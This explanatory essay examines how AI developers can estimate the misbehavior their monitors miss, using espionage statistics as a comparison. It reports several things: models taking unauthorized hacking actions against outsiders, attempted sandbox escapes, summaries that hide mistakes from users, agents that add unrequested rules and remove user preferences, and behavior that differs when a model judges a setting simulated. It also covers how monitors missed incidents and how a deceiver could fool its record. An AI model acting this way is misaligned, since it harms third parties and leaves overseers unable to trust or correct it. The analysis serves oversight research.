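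OpenAI did publish a rate for one kind of misbehavior. During long tasks, its models write summaries of their work to continue from later, and some of these summaries included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reported that OpenAI had detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, a later model. These rates are much more useful than a list of examples because they have a stated denominator, but they include only detected cases, so the eightfold fall may partly reflect what the monitor could recognize.

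We also can't rank developers by the number of incidents they announce. Anthropic has four incidents from its own records on the list because it searched them, and it found the fourth when it searched again. Another developer with the same models and the same faulty tests would have none if it had never looked. The law does little to correct this, because a company that doesn't read its transcripts has nothing to report. The Next Web pointed out that the duty to report serious incidents in Europe, and the one OpenAI has asked Congress to create, both begin only once a company knows that something has happened.

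## Can AI developers measure what their monitors miss?

AI developers can test their own detection in ways that no security service can. They can search the same transcripts twice, test a new monitor on an old incident, or put a model back in the situation where it misbehaved. They can also train a model to misbehave and see whether auditors notice. Each method gives a detection rate for some set of cases, but developers need the rate for the cases nobody has found, which may be quite different.

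### Searching the same transcripts twice

Anthropic's widest scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. If we treat the known cases and the scan's results as two lists, capture-recapture estimates four incidents in total (4 × 4 ÷ 4), which would leave none undetected.

This conclusion is much too strong, because the two searches weren't independent. Both used AI models to look for unauthorized internet access. If there were 24 serious incidents, and 20 of them left signs that neither search could recognize, both searches would find the same four and the formula would still give four.

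A second search by people would be more independent, but Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, far too many for people to check adequately. To be 95% sure that Claude missed fewer than ten incidents, they would have to read about a quarter of the transcripts, or 2.4 million, chosen at random, and find no missed incidents. If they read 3,000 and found none, Claude could still have missed as many as 9,200.

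It might be more practical to show the AI reader fragments of a transcript instead of the whole. Anthropic took the results that Claude Mythos 5 had received at each step of its incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Searching fragments might therefore catch cases that searching whole transcripts misses, although Anthropic tried this only on an incident it had already found.

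Coverage was also low before the summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward.

### Showing old incidents to monitors

Anthropic also ran several existing monitors on transcripts of its first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers block hacking requests to its released models. Its auto-mode classifier checks a coding agent's actions before the agent takes them. Its offline monitor, a version of Claude followed by a second filter, reads transcripts afterward, including the model's written reasoning.

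| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model | Incidents caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers (turns flagged) | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% | 3 of 3 |
| Auto mode (actions denied) | 66% | 55% | 7% | 2 of 3 |
| Offline monitor (actions flagged) | About 1% | About 50% | No rate given | 2 of 3 |

Detecting two out of three cases gives an estimated detection rate of 67%, but with so few cases the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. Even detecting all three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29%.

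The cyber classifiers' perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. They triggered near the start of each transcript, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would presumably have stopped the harmless runs too. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, when the models were following instructions. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in hacking tests because they flag too much.

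The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three. When the company removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions instead of 1%. So even for a single incident, a monitor's sensitivity can depend on what it is shown.

The detection rate also depends on what counts as catching a run. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, so a 1% flag rate would mean about 19 flags if it held throughout. Anthropic still judged that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A developer who sends every flagged action to a human reviewer would get a different rate from one who investigates only runs with many flags.

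These tests also inherit the selection bias of the search that found the incidents. Suppose there were 50 incidents, ten obvious and 40 subtle, and the search found eight of the obvious ones and two of the subtle ones. If a monitor catches 90% of obvious incidents and 10% of subtle ones, we would expect it to catch 74% of the ten known cases but only 26% of all 50. Anthropic could not discover this difference by replaying the known cases, however many times it did so.

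Anthropic reports that the blocking monitors it built after the July incidents reliably catch the behavior in these transcripts. But the monitors' designers already knew about the incidents, so we can't tell from this how well the monitors would do on unfamiliar incidents.

### Putting models back in the same situation

Anthropic then built a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, planting harmful software or deceiving a person. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

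In the July review of real transcripts, by contrast, only six of 141,006 runs were affected, or 0.004%. The simulated rate for Mythos 5 is about 19,000 times higher. The two figures cover different models and different acts, and the six are only the runs that the search found. But most of the gap probably comes from the choice of denominator, because very few of the 141,006 runs gave a model the same opportunity:

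share of runs with an incident = share of runs with the opportunity × share of opportunities the model takes

Six incidents would mean that about seven runs offered an opportunity if models took 82% of their opportunities, about 20 if they took 30%, and about 600 if they took 1%. The July count fits all three rates, just as a count of caught spies fits many combinations of base rate and detection rate.

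Whether the newer models will cause fewer incidents also depends on how many opportunities they have to misbehave. In the simulation, Mythos 5 misbehaved 2.6 times as often as Opus 5. If developers run Opus 5 in three times as many situations like this one, total incidents could still go up.

The simulated rates should themselves be read with caution. Anthropic used an automated auditor that actively tries to provoke misbehavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The results also vary a lot between scenarios. The second column below shows how often models tried to break out of a simulated test environment during ordinary programming tasks, and the third how often they carried out a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face:

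| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape | Simulated Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 looks worse than Sonnet 4.6 in the first column and far better in the second. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, but its rate in the hacking exercise is lower than that of Opus 5, which wasn't involved in any of the four known incidents.

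Anthropic got similarly mixed results when it started models partway through the real transcripts and let them take one turn. Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always went ahead from the key point in the internal research model's transcript. A developer who had replayed only one of these incidents could have concluded that Opus 5 was safe or that it was worse than its predecessors, depending on which one it chose.

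### Planting faults for auditors to find

A security service can stage a betrayal to see whether its officers notice, and developers can similarly train a model to have a known fault. Auditors look for the fault without knowing what it is, and people who know check their answers.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from the automated systems that rate models during training. They taught it about errors in those systems, then trained it to exploit some of the errors. It also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the others could also examine its internal workings and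 training data.

This shows that an audit can uncover a hidden aim, but 75% isn't a general detection rate. All four teams examined the same model, so the figure is the share of teams that found one particular fault, which is weak evidence of how many faults a team would find in general.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a collection of 56 models that have 14 kinds of planted behavior, such as a secret political loyalty. The models don't admit the behavior when asked. An AI agent audited them, and its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples, and extra training against confessing made the audits harder still.

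A detection rate for planted faults depends partly on how the researchers planted them. Real faults arise by accident during training, and nobody knows whether they are easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Anthropic planted a fault that is probably closer to a natural one. It trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 of its own training environments in which models had cheated, or could have. That model carried out the simulated Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did. This makes their clean results more informative, because we know the test can expose at least one model with a serious fault. A model that attacked in 38% of runs would have less than a 1% chance of producing ten clean runs in a row. But a model that attacked in one run in 1,000 would probably pass the same test.

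One natural fault has already escaped an audit. Anthropic acknowledged that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as it later found in these incidents. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. A planted fault would have helped only if it had led the company to try such an exercise.

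The people who review flags need testing too. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives, so models kept training in those environments for longer than they should have. Such mistakes lower the overall detection rate, as do mistakes in the investigations that follow a failed polygraph. A developer could measure the size of this effect by mixing staged cases into the flags reviewers normally receive, without telling them.

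### Forecasting rare misbehavior from small samples

Some misbehavior is too rare to appear in any practical test. If a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 1.4 million cases in 481 million runs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes estimating the probability that a model will misbehave in response to each request, instead of only recording whether it does. Researchers can measure this probability even when it is tiny. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, so they can calculate its chance of writing a particular dangerous text without waiting for it to do so.

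Most requests have almost no chance of producing the behavior, so the risk comes mainly from a few extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows. If p is the highest probability among n requests, then approximately:

−ln(p) = C × n^(−k)

Researchers estimate the constants C and k from the riskiest requests in a small test and then extend the curve. For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The formula then predicts:

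| Number of requests | Highest chance of the behavior |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who made 1,000 requests, asking each question once, would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. In experiments, the method could forecast behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry across up to a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had tested.

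The developer has to choose the behavior in advance, though, so the method can't reveal misbehavior that nobody has thought of. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests. Anthropic's four incidents happened because machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet. A sample of runs on offline machines would not have contained the riskiest situations, so even carefully extending the curve would not have accounted for them.

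### Models that recognize a test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said the environment was simulated, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognize a test and behave better than normal. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but reasoned that the parties it met were bots or actors.

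The models were right that they were in a simulation, so their behavior might be less worrying than the rates suggest. But during the real incident, Mythos 5 also kept saying, wrongly, that it was in a simulation, so we can't assume that a model will stop doing harm once the systems are real.

Test recognition can therefore bias a measured rate in either direction. Suppose one model does harm in 90% of the runs it classifies as fake and in none of the others. If it classifies 90% of simulations and 5% of real situations as fake, it will do harm in 81% of test runs and 4.5% of real ones. Now suppose a second model classifies runs with the same accuracy but does harm in 90% of those it classifies as real and in none of the others. It will do harm in only 9% of test runs but about 86% of real ones, so testing would make the far more dangerous model look much safer.

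To correct for this, a developer needs to know what the model believes about its situation, and the model's statements about that are unreliable. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged that it might in 13% of its answers. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the model's operators wouldn't read, the figure rose to 27%.

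### How much does a lack of known cases prove?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally and is unknown to the company. Its four supporting claims are based on the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

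This argument is better than pointing to the lack of known cases, but its strength depends on how independent the four claims are. Suppose we start with a 20% chance of such a fault and each claim halves the odds. The chance falls to about 1.5% if the claims are independent, but only to about 11% if they all depend on the same tests and so count as one.

AI developers can probably measure some of what their monitors miss. Anthropic, for example, has evidence about its training process beyond how its models behave. But its good experience with earlier models is reassuring only if its tests would have exposed a serious fault in them. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes, which would weaken several lines of evidence at once.

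METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that nothing was redacted and that it didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summed up METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

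A review of this kind can find mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning, but it can't provide independent evidence that there are no further incidents. If Anthropic overlooked a case, it would be missing from the report and METR would have no way to discover it. We therefore shouldn't count METR's agreement as a second clean result in addition to Anthropic's own.

METR's future reviews may be more informative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, said the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The October review was done without this access. With it, METR could choose its own transcripts and search them with its own tools, which would come closer to the independent second list that capture-recapture requires.

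### Did Claude sabotage its users' code?

Auditors can also report betrayals that didn't happen. In late November 2026, several software developers claimed that Claude had secretly sabotaged their work. Some reached this conclusion by asking another company's AI model to look for sabotage.

The best-known claim came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, an audit with Google's Gemini 4 Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had deliberately sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. Kozloski published a code change that listed Claude Opus 5.5 as a co-author, but not the logs behind the IQ claim.

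Keeper said that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. According to Kozloski's account in Freedom Bunker, the company's machine-learning lead had asked Claude to keep every preference unless doing so hurt accuracy. Claude agreed, but its helper agents later classed ethnicity and skin tone as protected and excluded them. On October 22, Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later another agent removed them, and Claude reported the change as a fix.

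One of the two people Kozloski invited to check the logs disputed that this happened silently. He pointed out that Claude had told the engineer that day that "the fix drops those preferences", and that the code went to review with a one-line note about it. Kozloski replied that only an automated program had read every line, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

If the published records are genuine, Neon found a harmful change to the code. They don't show that Claude meant to damage the company, which is what sabotage usually means. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic blamed overcaution, his company's term for Claude becoming too attached to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. He wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". That doesn't rule out sabotage, since Mythos 5 attacked outside companies without being trained to.

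The developers had some reason to be suspicious. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it deliberately weakened the model's help with some AI development work without telling users. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic soon apologized and, in a statement quoted by Willison, promised to notify users whenever this happened. But the hidden limits targeted work such as building systems to train large models, so they don't explain the changes to a dating app.

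Claude's confessions are poor evidence. One user got it to write that Keeper's case was "sabotage of that user, full stop", though it added that it couldn't confirm or rule out a motive. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reported a warning from Cmpnd founder Drew Breunig that a chatbot can accept blame and apologize even when its original decision was justified.

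The wording of the audit instructions is another problem. Kozloski said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Another developer asked Neon to find where Claude had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and it classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". A model given such instructions may report ordinary mistakes and reasonable precautions as sabotage, and we don't know how often Neon does this.

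To find out, someone could give Neon the same instruction and similar code written by people and other AI models, with the names removed. If Neon reported sabotage in 30% of Claude's projects and 28% of the others, its findings would be almost no evidence against Claude. If it reported sabotage in only 2% of the others, the findings would be much stronger evidence. The comparison should also include some code with planted sabotage, because an audit that rarely raises false alarms may also miss real cases.

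Without a comparison like this, a dramatic finding can mean very little, because false alarms can far outnumber real cases when real cases are rare, as in polygraph screening. If one project in 1,000 contains deliberate sabotage, and an audit catches 90% of those cases but also flags 20% of innocent projects, only about one in 220 flagged projects contains sabotage. If 1,000 developers each ran this audit on one project, about 200 would get false alarms and could post alarming screenshots on social media, while the 800 or so whose audits found nothing would have little reason to post.

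## Does the human record justify trusting opaque AI systems?

Employers can't see what their staff really want, but they hand over keys and passwords anyway, and most of the time nothing terrible happens. This suggests an argument for relying on AI systems that are opaque in the same way:

1. Nobody can inspect the motives of the people we trust.
2. Few of those people betray us.
3. Being unable to inspect motives is therefore tolerable, in AI systems as well as in people.

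Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made a related argument about decision-making software in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). They reviewed evidence that human decision-making is often opaque too, and worried that people hold automated decisions to "an unrealistically high standard". Their argument is about how well decisions can be explained, not about loyalty, so it doesn't depend on how rare betrayal is.

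Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, didn't dispute that AI can be as transparent as people are, but he replied that equal opacity doesn't mean equal risk. He argued that we tolerate human opacity because the hidden processes in people are "stable, uniform across humans, and safe", whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. No human would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, he wrote, but some theorists fear that an AI might. His more ordinary example was discrimination, which AI could practice in new and better-hidden ways. He allowed that people and AI might deserve the same standard if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as we do, and people had watched it for a long time.

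On Hill's view, then, we trust opaque people because of their long record. We still need to check whether that record is as good as the argument requires, and whether we can learn anything about AI from it.

### How rare is betrayal among people with clearances?

PERSEREC lists 209 known American spies from 1947 to 2015. For comparison, ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937 people eligible for a clearance on October 1, 2019. About 2.9 million of them had access to classified information, and the rest could get it if their jobs required it.

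Dividing 209 by 4.2 million overstates the rate, because many more people than that have held clearances since 1947. If three million people held one at any time and kept it for 20 years on average, the total would be about ten million. The table uses both denominators and multiplies the known cases by 3, 10 and 100 to allow for undetected spies:

| Share of spies ever caught | Total spies | Out of 4.2 million people | Out of 10 million people |
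|---|---|---|---|
| All | 209 | 1 in 20,300 | 1 in 48,000 |
| One in 3 | 627 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 16,000 |
| One in 10 | 2,090 | 1 in 2,030 | 1 in 4,800 |
| One in 100 | 20,900 | 1 in 203 | 1 in 480 |

Even if the authorities caught only one spy in 100, more than 99% of cleared people were loyal. On that assumption, the share who spied rises to 1 in 141 if we count only the 2.9 million people with actual access. It falls to about 1 in 310 of all cleared people if we count only the 138 caught spies known to have held clearances when they began. Herbig lists another 62 who held none and nine whose status is unknown.

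The number of clearances is uncertain. The government only began collecting these figures systematically in 2010, and they can change quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015), the total fell from 5.1 million to 4.5 million in the year to October 2014. But errors of this size are small compared with a hundredfold correction.

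The arrest record can't rule out a correction factor larger than 100, but the limits of foreign intelligence services make one less likely. If spying careers lasted five years on average, a hundredfold correction (20,900 spies over 68 years) would mean about 1,500 active at any time. East Germany's foreign intelligence service had about that many spies in 1989, so the figure is high but not absurd. A thousandfold correction would mean about 15,000 active spies, and foreign services would have needed enough officers to run them.

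*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) gives a much lower rate, calculating that a native-born American had a 1 in 13.1 million chance per year of being identified as a spy between 1990 and 2019. This rate is less relevant than it looks because it covers the whole native-born population, most of whom have no secrets to sell. The paper also defines spies very broadly. Of the 1,485 it counts, 815 had broken arms export laws, including 281 who supplied probable criminals in Mexico.

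The rates in the table also describe people the government had vetted. It's hard to tell how much the vetting helped, partly because the official data are poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed data agencies had submitted on matters such as the speed and number of investigations, and found more than 60% of them unreliable.

The second step of the argument therefore holds up fairly well for cleared Americans. Even with a large correction for undetected cases, few of them seem to have betrayed their country.

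### Why a low rate doesn't mean low damage

A rate counts a spy's failed first attempt the same as a long and successful career. In 1984 Marta Velazquez, a graduate student who was already a Cuban agent, recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. By Herbig's account, the two traveled secretly to Cuba the next year on false passports, and their training there included practice polygraphs. Montes became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years, until the FBI arrested her in 2001.

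Velazquez worked for several government agencies and gave Cuba the identities of at least two American intelligence agents. The FBI learned about her only when it questioned Montes in 2002. Another Cuban spy, Kendall Myers, had taught at the school where Velazquez and Montes met. He and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years.

These four people are about 2% of the known spies, and there was roughly one of them for every million people cleared in 2019. Herbig wrote that Montes alone seriously damaged American intelligence.

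The benefits of spying can be just as concentrated. Nowrasteh cited a study by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who estimated that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. They found that relatively few valuable pieces of information produced most of the gains.

So the expected damage depends on more than the rate:

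expected damage = people with access × base rate × average damage per offender

Suppose an organization of 100,000 people has 20 spies. Nineteen of them do one unit of damage each, and the other does 1,000. Without that one spy, the base rate would fall from 0.020% to 0.019%, but the damage would fall by 98%.

Caught spies are a poor guide to the average damage spies do, because well-placed and careful spies are often the hardest to find. They are an even worse guide to the damage an AI system could do, because a developer can run the same model in thousands of places at once.

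### What developers can check that employers can't

An AI system is in some ways easier to judge than a person. An employer sees very little of what an employee does and none of what she thinks. A developer can search a model's transcripts again after learning of a new kind of misbehavior, and can test auditors by planting faults for them to find.

Perhaps the biggest advantage of studying AI systems is that researchers can rerun them. Nobody can send Montes back to 1984 to find out what would have made her refuse, but Anthropic did something similar with its models. It restarted them partway through the incident transcripts and could also change the evidence in front of them.

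Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 changed little when given clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The internal research model looked the most trustworthy of the three because it stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. But in most of the reruns, it kept attacking. An employer with only the original record might have credited good judgment for what was probably luck.

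Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, which no employer can do with its employees. The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Though thin, this evidence means a model's motives aren't completely hidden.

Nora Belrose argued in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope and Belrose* that even if developers could influence AI only through the instructions they give it, "we'd be in a better spot than with humans", because they can run many controlled experiments. If she is right, developers have little need to argue from human loyalty, since they could judge each model on its own results.

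These advantages have limits besides unread records and models that recognize tests. Reruns work best if the model stays the same, but a system that kept learning while it worked would be slightly different each time.

### A million copies are not a million employees

Suppose an organization has a million employees, and each has an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of being a traitor. It will have about 20 traitors, and almost certainly no more than 40.

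Now suppose it replaces them with a million copies of one model, and there is a 1 in 50,000 chance that this model is disposed to betray it. The expected number of traitors is still 20, but the organization will almost always have none. On the rare occasions when it has any, it will have a million, and precautions designed for 20 wouldn't help much.

Many ordinary safeguards assume that people fail independently. If two employees must approve every payment and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a traitor, the chance that both are is 1 in 2.5 billion. Two copies of the model would share any disposition to betray, so requiring both to approve the payment leaves the chance at 1 in 50,000.

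Copies also make a clean record less informative. Statisticians use this formula to find how many independent observations a group of related ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for runs that always turn out the same way. A million runs give only as much information as about 100 independent runs if the correlation is 0.01, and as much as a single run if it is 1.

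If the checks work, a million clean runs of a model are good evidence that it rarely misbehaves under the same conditions. They are much weaker evidence about new conditions or the next model. Even if ten independently trained models all had clean records, that would be compatible with about a quarter of all such models having a dangerous disposition. Successive models from one developer aren't independent, because they share much of their training.

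Human betrayals can be connected too. Velazquez recruited Montes, and one Cuban service ran all the double agents who fooled the CIA. But the members of a human workforce don't all share a single disposition. Uniformity, which Hill counted among the reasons for trusting people, can therefore also be a danger. It is reassuring only when a long record shows that the shared traits are safe.

An AI model rarely has time to build such a record. The four incidents Anthropic found in its own records involved four different models, and by September it was testing two newer ones. It found the January incident seven months later, when the model involved was already an early version of an older one, trained on a significantly different mix of tasks. A bad record goes out of date just as a good one does, so we may learn just as little about later models from the incident. A seven-month delay would hardly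 matter with a person. Montes, for example, was essentially the same person a year later.

The monitor may also have the same weaknesses as the model it watches. Anthropic's offline monitor, itself a version of Claude, accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the systems were simulated. Using another company's model as the monitor might help, but not if both companies trained their models on similar text with similar methods.

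### Is it loyalty or restraint?

The human record can't tell us how many people stay loyal only because betrayal is difficult or dangerous. Herbig listed five things that espionage requires: an opportunity, the idea, a motive, a lack of internal constraints, and external constraints that don't work. If any one of them is missing, there is no spy to count. In simplified form:

rate of betrayal = share who are willing × share of the willing who act

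A spying rate of 1 in 20,000 could mean that one person in 20,000 is willing to spy and always does. It could also mean that one in 200 is willing, but fear or a lack of opportunity stops 99 out of 100 of them. If those restraints disappeared, betrayal would become 100 times as common in the second case and stay the same in the first.

The law restrains human insiders, and several of the spies on Herbig's list received life sentences. An AI system can't be imprisoned. Its developer can shut it down or retrain it, but we don't know whether that prospect would deter it.

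*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that human honesty and helpfulness rely on people having roughly equal power, a balance that wouldn't exist between people and a far more intelligent AI. A system that nobody could punish wouldn't have to worry, as an employee does, about what colleagues will do if it cheats them.

We also judge people partly by involuntary signs. *Reasons not to trust AI*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that evolution has tuned human trust to subtle cues that are hard to fake, such as nervousness when lying, and that an AI that seems trustworthy on a video call needn't have the same cues. The post is probably right about AI, but it overstates how well people spot liars. Montes worked among intelligence officers for years, and whatever cues she gave off didn't stop her.

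*Reasons not to trust AI* makes a stronger point when it says that people may be the wrong comparison. It points out that AI is a product made by companies with their own interests, and suggests that the standards we apply to other technologies might be more sensible. For example, a regulator wouldn't approve a new autopilot just because human pilots rarely crash on purpose.

The motives also differ. Herbig found that money was a motive for 28% of the Americans who began spying from 1990 on, and divided loyalties for 22%. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise Claude had been given. Knowing how many government employees will sell secrets for cash barely helps us estimate how often a model will break into a stranger's computer to finish its task.

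So the argument fails at its third step. The human record shows that we can live with hidden motives in people whom the government has vetted, whom the law can punish, and who mostly fail one at a time. It doesn't justify extending the same trust to AI systems, because that trust would need separate evidence.

### Could a capable deceiver fool its own record?

Optimists such as Belrose can point out that this evidence is already better than any we have about people. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. If today's models don't hide their actions, their transcripts are a fairly good guide to their behavior.

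A model might also be reliable without being much like a person. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared AI motives to image-recognition systems, which can be dependable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would. He thought a mix of strange drives might be adequate in the same way. But he wrote that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with such drives to turn down opportunities for power over people "seems extremely dangerous".

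Nate Soares, a prominent critic of current AI development, is more pessimistic. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he compared trusting today's well-behaved models to trusting that squirrels will never invent birth control because they are so good at reproducing. Evolution also shaped humans to reproduce, and we invented birth control once we were clever enough. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so their behavior so far is no evidence of what they would do if they were more intelligent.

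Transcripts have the same problem. If a deceptive model could foresee every check and behave perfectly whenever one might catch it, its records would look just like those of a loyal model, and even 481 million clean transcripts would be no evidence of loyalty. A search is also most likely to find the models that don't hide what they do, so the lack of concealment in the known incidents is only limited reassurance.

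The current records still have some value, however. A model probably has to be bad at hiding before it becomes good at it, much as the American record contains many clumsy spies along with a few skilled ones. If models were starting to conceal their actions, we should expect to find some failed attempts in the transcripts, so a careful search that finds none is some evidence that they aren't. This reasoning works only if the ability to deceive develops gradually, because a new model that went from being unable to hide to hiding well in a single step would leave no clumsy attempts to find.
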